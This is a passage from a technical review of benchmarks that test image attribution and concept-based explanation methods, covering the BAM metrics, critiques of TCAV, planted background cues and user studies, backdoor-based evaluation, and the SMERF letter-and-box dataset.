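In the main version, $f_1$ is the object network and $f_2$ the scene network. If a method gives the object's pixels an average attribution of 0.60 for the object network and 0.15 for the scene network, its MCS is 0.45. An edge detector that gives them an average of 0.50 for both networks scores 0.

Checking only that the object gets little attribution from the scene network is not enough, because a map of zeros would pass, and a value of 0.3 may be high for one method and low for another. The subtraction in MCS solves the first problem, since a map of zeros scores 0. It only partly solves the second, since a method whose values are all half as large has half the contrast.

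Yang and Kim rescale the maps they display to run from 0 to 1, but averaging over the object would still favour smooth maps. A Grad-CAM map can have values near 1 across most of a dog, whereas a grainy gradient map has a few bright pixels among many dark ones. If the gradient map averages 0.15 over the dog when only the dog matters, its contrast cannot exceed 0.15.

The relative version of the score avoids this problem. Here $f_1$ is a scene network trained with dogs in $k$ of the ten classes, and $f_2$ is the one trained with dogs in all ten. Yang and Kim compute the score as $k$ rises, then correlate the results with the drop in accuracy when the dog is removed. A correlation doesn't depend on a method's scale. But the drop is almost a step function of $k$, so the correlation mostly measures whether a method's attribution also falls between six classes and seven, and measures little about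 finer gradations.

The contrast score also works for TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which the 2017 paper introduced. TCAV does not mark pixels. It measures whether a whole class depends on a concept such as "dog". The user collects images with and without dogs, records a layer's activations for each, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the "dog" direction. If $h_c(a)$ is the score of class $c$ as a function of the layer's activations $a$, the TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which

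$$\nabla h_c(a)\cdot v>0,$$

meaning that a tiny step towards "dog" would raise the class score. Yang and Kim used 100 images with dogs and 100 without, discarded scores that failed a significance test, and averaged the rest over the network's layers.

### Input dependence rate

The input dependence rate (IDR) needs only the scene network. It compares an image that has a pasted object, $x_{\text{with}}$, with the same scene before pasting, $x_{\text{without}}$, and looks at the same region in both:

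$$\text{IDR}=\text{share of pairs with } g(f,x_{\text{with}})<g(f,x_{\text{without}}).$$

The object hides part of the scene. The network can use the scene but ignores the object, so the attribution in that region should fall. If a dog hides a pillow in a bedroom and the region's average attribution falls from 0.25 to 0.10, the pair counts as a success. If 80 of 100 pairs succeed, the IDR is 0.80. Yang and Kim call the remaining 0.20 the false-positive rate, the share of images in which a method would mislead a viewer into thinking that the object mattered.

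If a random mask replaces the object's mask, the rate is 50 per cent, because the average is as likely to go up as down. The best possible score may be less than 100 per cent, because a tie counts as a failure. For example, if the dog covers a bare wall that the network never used, an exact method gives the region zero both times.

### Input independence rate

The input independence rate (IIR) tests the opposite requirement, that a map should stay the same if nothing relevant has changed. Yang and Kim construct a patch $\delta$ that is visible to people but barely affects the network. Starting from a picture of a dog, they adjust it step by step to minimize

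$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert^2-\eta_1\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\mathcal R.$$

The first term keeps the network's output scores where they were, the second rewards a strong patch, so that the procedure does not simply erase the dog, and $\mathcal R$ keeps the changes inside the patch and the pixel values within the valid range. In one of their examples the first term was only 0.2 and the dog was plain to see. The metric is then

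$$\text{IIR}=\text{share of images with }\frac{|g(f,x+\delta)-g(f,x)|}{g(f,x)}<t.$$

They set $t$ to 10 per cent because they judged by eye that larger changes are noticeable. An image passes if the region's average goes from 0.20 to 0.21, a change of 5 per cent, but fails if it goes from 0.20 to 0.30, a change of 50 per cent. If 15 of 100 images pass, the IIR is 0.15. Unlike the other two metrics, this one works with any network whose gradients the tester can compute.

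A linear network with two input pixels shows which methods will have trouble. Let $f(x)=x_1-x_2$, and suppose the patch raises both pixels from 1 to 4, which leaves the output at 0. The gradient is $(1,-1)$ before and after, so a gradient map passes. Gradient times input changes from $(1,-1)$ to $(4,-4)$, quadrupling its positive part, so it fails. Yang and Kim conclude that multiplying an explanation by the image is a questionable practice.

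That conclusion needs a qualification, because the first pixel in the example does add 3 to the output and the second does subtract 3. Gradient times input gives both values, which sum to zero over the region. The method fails because the metric drops the negative value. A heatmap showing only positive values would mislead a viewer, but the error comes partly from how people display the map.

### How the methods ranked

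Yang and Kim compared TCAV with six pixel-based methods. They computed the main contrast scores on 10,000 images and each of the two rates on 100.

| Method | Model contrast | Input dependence | Input independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | High | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Grad-CAM | High | Among the best two | Among the best two |
| Gradient | Low | Among the best two | Among the best two |
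| Guided Backpropagation | Low, with nearly constant maps | Below the best two | Fails on over 80% of images |
| SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Below Grad-CAM | Below the best two | Fails on over 80% of images |

TCAV's contrast followed the drop in accuracy most closely, with Grad-CAM just behind. Because this comparison is a correlation, the smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps alone does not explain its lead over the other pixel-based methods. The rankings on the main contrast score changed little when Yang and Kim varied the objects' size and position.

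Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed from one network to another. The dog's edges stayed visible whatever the commonality, and the patch that the network did not use stood out clearly. The method did better on CLEVR-XAI, which varies the question but keeps the network the same. BAM instead compares networks that all started from the same pre-trained weights. Their early layers may have remained similar, which would matter most for a method that draws much of its detail from those layers.

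The plain gradient did well on both rates and badly on contrast, because the rates ignore how large a correct change is. Suppose a gradient map gives the dog 0.12 for the object network and 0.08 for the scene network, and gives the scene behind the dog 0.10. The contrast is a mere 0.04, yet the pair counts as a full success for input dependence, since 0.08 is less than 0.10. Trivial maps can split the metrics even further:

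| Map | Model contrast | Input dependence | Input independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value at every pixel of every image | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge detector | 0 | Depends on whether the object or the scene behind it has more edges | Low if the patch adds edges |

A method that never reacts to its input gets a perfect input independence rate, so that rate means little on its own. Yang and Kim recommend choosing a metric by the kind of mistake one most needs to avoid. Gevaert and colleagues later compared more methods, metrics and datasets and confirmed that different metrics seem to measure different properties of a map. They also found that results on one dataset need not hold on another, which is a reason not to treat BAM's ranking of methods as general. Small differences in either rate may be sampling error, since a rate of 80 per cent measured on 100 images has a standard error of 4 points.

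### TCAV under closer examination

TCAV performed very well on BAM, but two later papers that reused BAM's images, both co-authored by Been Kim, found serious faults in TCAV. Goyal and colleagues pasted one object, at a fixed size and position, into different proportions of the bathroom and shower images. They could make each test image with and without the object, so they could compute the object's true effect, which is the average change in the network's output when the object appears.

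| Bathrooms with object | Showers with object | True effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.723 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.328 | 0.944 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.604 | 0.988 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.694 | 1.000 |

TCAV ranks the four networks correctly but greatly understates their differences. The two columns are not on the same scale, since a TCAV score is a share of images and should be about 0.5 for a concept with no influence, but the true effect grows fivefold while TCAV rises only from 0.723 to 1. TCAV was plainly wrong in a simpler test, in which Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones when 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical bars were red. The network ignored colour completely, but TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1. BAM's main comparison could not have exposed this error, because its objects have no correlation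 with the scene labels.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, retrained two networks on BAM and repeated TCAV with many resampled sets of concept images. A concept that a network does not use should score 0.5, but its score flipped between 0 and 1 from one set to the next. TCAV counts only the sign of the derivative, so an influence of 0.0001 in every image yields a score of 1, just as a large influence would.

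This means that a higher contrast is not always better. If TCAV scores both networks correctly, "dog" gets 1 for the object network and 0.5 for the scene network, a contrast of 0.5. A contrast of 1 means that TCAV gave the scene network a 0, wrongly implying that dogs count against the scene in every image. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, the median contrast for "dog" was 1.00, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 1.

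Schrouff and colleagues replaced the sign with a quantity modelled on Integrated Gradients, which measures how much of the change in the predicted probability comes from the concept's direction. The contrast for "dog" in the same layer was then 0.75, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.79. The new version was much weaker in earlier layers, with a contrast for "dog" close to zero. They also found that a linear classifier could identify the scene from the deeper layers of the object network, although that network's predictions don't depend on the scene. Finding a concept in a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it, and a method that starts by looking for the concept has to test separately whether it is used.

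### What BAM leaves out

*Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021) also used the images, with both sets of labels, to train a network that produces its own explanations, and compared its maps with those of standard methods. Most of the methods produced maps that looked reasonable, a more favourable result than Yang and Kim's scores suggest. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists fair representation learning as another use of the images.

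BAM ranks situations by importance without assigning an amount to any of them. The benchmark does not specify whether the dog should get 60 or 90 per cent of the object network's attribution, or how that share should be divided between its head and its legs. The contrast score is higher when the difference is larger, so a method that exaggerates the dog's importance to the object network can beat an exact one. This may be why *XAI-Units* (2025), a newer benchmark, lists BAM as having no ground truth. That is fair for the regions that matter, but too harsh overall, because the removal test does establish that one region is irrelevant to the network's decisions. A test of order alone would also miss the understated gap between networks in Han and Kim's heart scans.

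In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) argue that photographs make it hard to establish how a concept relates to the network's predictions or how similar two concepts are. They instead built a dataset of simple drawn elements, choosing the colour, shape, texture and other properties of each one. Their objection to photographs matters more for TCAV than for pixel-based methods, because a "dog" direction may also respond to fur-like textures in a scene, whereas the dog's outline is known exactly.

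The metrics measure false positives, so a method can score well while missing much of what a network uses. If the scene network recognizes a bedroom by the bed and the lamp, omitting the lamp from the map does not lower the input dependence score unless the object covers the lamp. The contrast score penalizes a method that misses the object entirely, but not one that finds only its brightest part. Yang and Kim leave metrics for such omissions to later work.

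For each network, an attribution method also has only one region to find. Kim and colleagues report results that roughly agree with BAM's in this simple case. But when they trained networks whose answer depended on a combination of regions, none of the ten methods they tested reached an average IoU of 0.5 with the correct regions. A good score on BAM is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a network that combines cues.

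Yang and Kim used only ResNet-50s, and Schrouff and colleagues added only EfficientNet-B3, another convolutional network, so their rankings do not cover transformers or the vision-language models now in wide use. Rerunning the benchmark on newer networks would take some work, since the only release of the package is for Python 2.

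## Planting a background correlation to see whether attribution methods find it

BAM's main comparison contains no background correlation, but other researchers make the correlation between background and label as strong as they can. A network trained on such images should rely on the background, and a correct attribution map should mark the background instead of the object. This setup imitates searching for cues that a network should not have learned.

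### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, cut birds and dogs out of photographs and pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, then tested it on skies and forests with no animals in them. It classified 97 per cent of these empty scenes correctly, the same as when the animals were present.

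This result proves that the network can classify the images from the background alone, but not that it makes no use of the animals. Suppose the sky puts "bird" 6 points ahead of "dog" and the bird adds another 4. The network would be right with only the sky or only the bird, and an exact method would give the bird 40 per cent of the attribution. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in a network they trained on the same dataset. It was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. They add that when a dog is cut out of an image, the outline of the hole also reveals the dog.

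Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with two ground-truth masks. The stricter mask is 1 at every background pixel and 0 on the animal. They made the looser mask by applying the attribution method to the empty background and multiplying the resulting map by the stricter mask. The looser mask therefore differs from method to method.

They measured agreement with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images in small windows and averages the results. For windows with means $\mu_x,\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2,\sigma_y^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

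$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares patterns. Identical images score 1, and random noise compared with the attribution maps scored about 0.000003. The table gives the averages over 190 images.

| Method | Stricter mask | Looser mask |
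|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LRP, several rules combined | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Deconvnet | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| PatternNet | 0.51 | 0.85 |
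| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.063 | 0.89 |

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines taken from the training set. PatternNet and PatternAttribution are designed to separate signal from noise in each layer's input and pass back only the signal.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from both masks that the methods identify the background. But VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad score below 0.1 on the stricter mask and have the two highest scores on the looser one. Both methods involve squaring, which turns 0.1 into 0.01 and leaves a few bright pixels on a nearly black map. In a background window where such a map averages 0.05 and the stricter mask is 1, the brightness factor is only about 0.10. The low scores may therefore be due to faint maps rather than attribution to the animals. The looser mask comes from the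 same method and is just as faint, so the match is close.

The looser mask mainly tests whether adding the animal leaves the map unchanged outside it, and whether the animal itself gets little attribution. An edge detector would lose points only for the animal's edges and the background edges it hides. A method that gave every pixel zero would produce a mask of zeros and get a perfect score. The range of 0.78 to 0.98 on this mask is therefore weak evidence that the methods found what the network used. The stricter mask does not have this flaw, but it requires even attribution over the whole background, and a network might recognize a bamboo forest from a few stalks.

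### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, a network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready for sale. One network was trained on ordinary photographs, and another on images in which each of the ten breeds had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees.

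| Method shown | Ordinary network: median (mean) | Network trained on matched backgrounds: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people clearly preferred the ordinary network. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the defective network slightly higher on average, although this method had the best score on the stricter mask. For every method, a majority said the defective network's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network.

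Participants were more decisive about a network trained on random labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2. They mostly cited its wrong predictions rather than its maps as their reason. The network that relied on backgrounds probably made few visible mistakes, because the test images had the same backgrounds as the training images.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In the 2020 experiment, the researchers knew which background to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the user does not know. They added one of three signals to the images in a single class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a background blur. The tasks were to estimate bone age from hand x-rays, grade arthritis from knee x-rays, and recognize dog breeds. In the bone-age task, for example, every pre-puberty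 x-ray might carry the tag.

They checked each network with a spurious score. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the predicted class of an image without the signal, $x^{+}$ the same image with the signal added, and $j$ the class that the signal accompanied in training. The score is

$$\text{SC}=P\big(\hat y(x^{+})=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big).$$

If adding the tag to 1,000 x-rays of other predicted classes changes 900 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This is better evidence of reliance than accuracy on empty backgrounds, because the signal has to change the prediction while the rest of the image is still present. But the tag could still change nearly a tenth of a normal network's predictions.

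They then used SSIM to make four comparisons:

| Measure | Map being tested | Compared with | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious network, image with signal | Mask of the signal | The method finds a signal the user knows about |
| Cause for concern | Spurious network, image without signal | Normal network's map of the same image | The method gives no warning about an unknown signal |
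| False alarm | Normal network, image with signal | Spurious network's map of the same image | The method wrongly suggests reliance |
| False alarm against ground truth | Normal network, image with signal | Mask of the signal | The method wrongly suggests reliance |

The next table gives the results for bone age. The paper's rule of thumb is that values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and above 0.75 high similarity.

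| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

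All four methods did moderately well or better at finding a known tag, and the results for stripes were similar. None of them found the blur. However, the paper's appendix gives much higher figures for bone age with blur, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison with the mask. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and its conclusions follow the lower figures.

Adebayo and colleagues do not isolate the reason for the poor results with blur, but the way the methods work suggests several possible reasons. A blur removes fine detail over a wide area without adding an object or edge, so the evidence is in how neighbouring pixels relate, and no single pixel stands out. Guided Backpropagation favours sharp edges, which a blur removes, and its score fell furthest, from 0.81 to 0.13. With its black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives almost no attribution to the dark surroundings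 of a hand in an x-ray. Even a perfect map would be hard to read, because it would mark the background without showing that the background's sharpness mattered.

The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no warning about an unknown tag. By their own rule of thumb, however, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for the normal and spurious networks. This difference may not be a useful warning, because two networks can produce different maps for reasons unrelated to the tag. A user also has no normal network to compare with.

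### Marking a signal that the network does not use

False alarms are easiest to see by comparing how well the maps match the tag's mask for a network that relies on the tag and for one that does not.

| Task | Network relies on tag? | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age | No | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
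| Knee | Yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee | No | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breed | Yes | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breed | No | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog images, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the network did not rely on the tag than when it did. For SmoothGrad on the knee x-rays, the match differed by only 0.01 depending on whether the network relied on the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore conclude very little about whether the network was relying on it.

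One likely cause is that the tag's letters are high-contrast, so methods that partly trace edges will mark them whatever the network has learned. A normal network's early layers also respond to letters, even if later layers hardly use that response. SSIM may exaggerate the problem, because a small tag's mask is black almost everywhere and a faint map can resemble it without marking the tag. The same effect would inflate the scores for finding a known tag, so the difference between the two networks is more informative than either score.

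Adebayo and colleagues also tested the concept-based method TCAV. It detected tags and stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, missed the blur, and gave fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. But its scores for other concepts, such as the bones a radiologist would examine, did not show that the model relied on a tag. A third approach ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It can find other images with tags, but only if the user starts from an image that has one.

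### A study with 200 people

For a second user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. In a control condition, participants saw only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale as before.

| Explanation | Uninformed, normal network | Uninformed, spurious network | Informed, normal network | Informed, spurious network |
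|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The informed participants who used TCAV were the only group to clearly reject the spurious network. The explanations were of some use to uninformed people, since those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious network a point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. But a one-point difference is hard to interpret, because informed people who saw only predictions rated the spurious network a point higher than the normal one, for no obvious reason.

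### Making the label depend on the planted feature

A network trained on the sky-and-bamboo images can still learn to recognize the animals. Zhou and colleagues remove this alternative by changing the labels as well as the images. Starting with photographs of two bird species, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original photograph then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$, the new labels are random and independent of the bird species.

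They then alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image labelled positive. The other alterations are blurring the outer part of the image, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a vertical stripe, and adding noise to a stripe. A network can now reach high accuracy only by using the alteration. A network with 95 per cent accuracy ignores the alteration in at most 10 per cent of images, by the same calculation as for the *Where's Waldo?* dataset but with two classes instead of six.

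The correct region must include every place where an alteration could have appeared, because a network may recognize a negative image by its lack of a watermark. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier tests, including BAM and the sky-and-bamboo experiment, for often overlooking this possibility.

They trained 100 networks with $r=0.5$ and examined the 70 per cent that reached at least 95 per cent accuracy. Almost all the attribution should have fallen in the altered region, but none of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in the altered region. A uniform map would place 40 per cent there. The methods often marked a watermark's region better when the watermark was present than when its absence was the evidence. This makes sense for a method such as LIME, which can hide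 an existing watermark but can't easily create a missing one.

The maps also failed to track how much the networks relied on the alteration. That reliance must have grown as training raised a network's accuracy, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a steady increase. Making the alteration more visible had no consistent effect on the maps either, again except for SHAP with watermarks.

In another test they raised $r$ towards 1, which made the birds informative again. The alteration still predicted the label perfectly, and the Shapley value gives a lower limit for its share of the credit. Let $a$ be the accuracy available from the original image alone, which is at most $r$. For a perfect network, adding the alteration to nothing raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it to the original image raises accuracy from $a$ to 1. The average gain is $(1.5-a)/2$, and dividing this by the total gain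 of 0.5 gives a share of $1.5-a$, which is at least $1.5-r$. With $r=0.8$, the alteration should get at least 70 per cent of the credit. Many of the maps fell outside the permitted range, including most of those from SHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values. This is less damaging than the failures at $r=0.5$, because the limit applies to shares of the network's accuracy, whereas the maps divide up its score on one image.

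Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. In one network with over 97 per cent accuracy, articles received 8.6 per cent of the total attention weight, which determines how much a language network draws on each word. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words, so this was barely better than chance. Rationale models, which select some words and then classify using only those, chose almost nothing but articles. But when half of the articles were decoys unrelated to the label, one type of rationale model often selected decoys and missed articles that were related to it.

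### A planted cue and one that nobody suspected

A method that passes a test with a planted cue has found that cue under favourable conditions. The researchers knew what the cue was, chose images that contained it, and computed the map for the class it accompanied. A user looking for an unsuspected cue may have none of these advantages. If 1 per cent of a hospital's x-rays have a tag and a user inspects 50 at random, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the 50 has a tag ($0.99^{50}\approx0.605$).

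Even if the cue is in the picture, the user has to judge whether a map that marks it is a false alarm. Suppose one network in ten relies on a certain tag, and a method marks the tag for 80 per cent of the networks that use it and 50 per cent of those that do not. Then only $0.08/(0.08+0.45)$, or about 15 per cent, of the networks whose maps mark the tag actually rely on it. A planted test that includes only networks trained to use the tag would measure the 80 per cent rate but not the rate of false alarms.

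Planted cues also tend to be stronger and simpler than natural ones. A network that relies mostly on a cow and a little on the grass will produce a less striking map than one that has learned only a watermark. Failure on a planted test is more informative than success, because a method that misses a cue the network must use can hardly be trusted to find a weaker one. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of this kind before using a method on a real network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion about unknown cues, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting them.

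### Newer tests

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) planted a cue using a backdoor attack, a technique from computer security. The attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and changes their labels, so that the trigger later controls the prediction. Each test image has a clean twin without the trigger. The researchers replaced the pixels that an attribution map ranked highest with the same pixels from the twin. If the map has found the trigger, this should remove it and restore the original prediction. Using pixels from the twin avoids the blacked-out patches that ordinary deletion tests leave in an image.

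Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on three datasets of photographs and traffic signs. Methods that score individual pixels, such as SmoothGrad and variants of Integrated Gradients, generally did better than Grad-CAM. This reverses part of BAM's ranking, perhaps because Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit BAM's large objects better than small triggers. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, making the cue more visible did not help the methods locate it. Results also depended on whether Yang and colleagues kept the sign of the attribution and whether they explained raw scores or probabilities, so a method's rank partly reflects such choices.

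Two papers deal with the problem of choosing images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in the training images of a ResNet-18 and applied Grad-CAM to a misclassified test image without the patch. The map could not show the patch because the test image did not contain it, so finding it required tracing the prediction back to the training images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead uses segmentation to group pixels into regions and combines the maps of many images. It detected planted cues that appeared in only a small fraction of images and hardly affected accuracy. However, if the underlying method marks tags that the network ignores, combining its maps may repeat the error.

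Cues that people cannot see need a different approach. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest x-ray, although a person may not see how. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses correlations between attribution maps to find regions linked to an attribute like this, so nobody has to recognize the cue by eye. The user still has to name the attribute, so the method searches for a cue that is already suspected.

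Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, come closer to the unsuspected case. They tested a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds without telling their method that the background mattered. The method cuts images into patches and breaks the network's activations down into ten concepts per class, such as "sea" or "bird feathers". It then takes the images that the network got wrong and computes how the activations would have to change to correct each error. A concept is suspicious if the correction adds it to waterbirds that the network missed and removes it from landbirds that the network took for waterbirds. The score is the average of the two rates:

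$$S=\tfrac12\,(\text{share of missed images where it is added}+\text{share of false positives where it is removed}).$$

If the correction adds "sea" to 70 per cent of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60 per cent of the images wrongly classified as waterbirds, the concept's score is 0.65. For concepts that scored above 0.55, background filled on average over 80 per cent of their most typical patches. Suppressing the highest-ranked concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points, which is good evidence that the network had used them.

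The method did less well on CelebA, a set of portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. The suspicious concepts had an average correlation of only 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts. On Waterbirds, the average for suspicious concepts was 0.39. Gender is not confined to one part of a picture, so patches may capture it poorly. The method also needs the network to make errors. If every waterbird in the available images were on water, a network that relied on the background would make few mistakes, and there would be little to analyse. Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.55 on datasets whose cues they knew, so it may not suit others.

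Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. For vision transformers, researchers have begun to trace how internal features combine to produce a prediction. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recovered the spurious features of seven ImageNet classes, including graffiti for "freight car", but earlier work had already reported those features, and the researchers started from images that contained them. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search by looking for features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it. It gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds from a transformer trained on ImageNet. Nobody planted those cues, so there is no complete list to show how many the search missed.

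## Checking what the trained model uses

A clean dataset narrows what a network can learn but usually leaves several possibilities. Even with the *Where's Waldo?* images, Domeniconi and colleagues had to assume that the networks used each whole shape. Other researchers examine the trained network itself, either by testing it on groups of images that differ in one feature or by removing parts of an image and measuring the response. A more drastic option is to skip training and set the weights by hand.

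Zhang and colleagues showed how easily a network can learn something other than what its designer intended. In their AttributionLab experiment, a network trained on just two images ignored the central objects. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right. After training, the researchers tested the network on copies that contained only the central object or only the one at the edge. It classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central objects, as it would if it gave the same answer for both central objects.

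They relate this to the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models use different information. A training set of two images is an extreme case, and randomizing the objects' positions would prevent a network from succeeding by checking only one corner. But a larger training set would not force the network to use both objects, because either one is enough.

### Twelve groups of letters and boxes

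Kim and colleagues built the SMERF benchmark to separate errors in the map from errors in the model. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and show white objects on a black background. Each image has the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and may also have a large box of 10 by 10 pixels, a small box of 4 by 4, or both. The objects appear at random positions. These options give $3\times2\times2=12$ groups of images.

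Kim and colleagues chose a rule, labelled every group by it and trained a network on the result. They did this for seven rules. Two are simple, because the answer depends on a single object (the large box in one case, the letter in the other). The other five are complex. One gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present, and in the other four the objects that matter depend on what else is in the picture. Here is one of those four:

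| Large box | Small box | Letter | Label | Map should mark | Map should avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present or absent | A | 0 | Letter | Small box, if present |
| Absent | Present or absent | B | 1 | Letter | Small box, if present |
| Present | Absent | A, B or none | 0 | Large box | Letter, if present |
| Present | Present | A, B or none | 1 | Both boxes | Letter, if present |

In an image with the large box and a B, the letter does not matter because the large box is present, and the label is 0 because the small box is absent. The expected map marks the large box and leaves out the letter. Images with neither the large box nor a letter have no label under this rule, so the training set contains only 10 of the 12 groups.

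The researchers tested the network on 400 new images from each group to check that it had learned the rule. Its accuracy was at least 97.5 per cent in nine groups and 91 per cent in the tenth, whose images had both boxes and a B.

Comparing two groups of images that differ in one object shows whether the network uses that object. Images with the large box and an A have the label 0, and adding the small box changes the label to 1. A network that ignored the small box would give the same answers in both groups, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100 per cent. The accuracies were 100 and 97.5 per cent, so the small box changed the answer nearly every time. The same comparison can show that the network uses an object it should ignore. With both boxes present, adding a B lowered the accuracy from 100 to 91 per cent, so the network had not quite learned to ignore the letter.

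Group accuracy shows which objects change the network's answer, but not how the network computes it. All the objects are white, so a network could in principle add up the white area. Suppose an A covers 60 pixels and a B covers 70. Then each of the 12 combinations has a different total, such as 116 for the two boxes alone and 160 for the large box with an A. A network that used the total to determine the label would pass the test for any rule. It would also use every white pixel, including those of the letter that the expected map leaves out. Detecting shapes is probably easier for a convolutional network than measuring area so precisely, and nothing suggests that Kim and colleagues' networks measured area, but group accuracy alone can't rule it out.

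### Scores for relevant and irrelevant objects

Kim and colleagues measured the share of attribution on the relevant objects, or mass accuracy, and the share on the irrelevant ones. They preferred these shares to IoU because the threshold used to compute IoU can hide attribution on a second object. In their example, a map gives 1 to each pixel of the relevant object, 0.8 to each pixel of an irrelevant one and 0.001 to the background. The relevant object's share is 0.75 and the irrelevant object's is 0.24. But if only the highest-scoring pixels are kept, as many as the relevant object has, the IoU is 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the irrelevant one.

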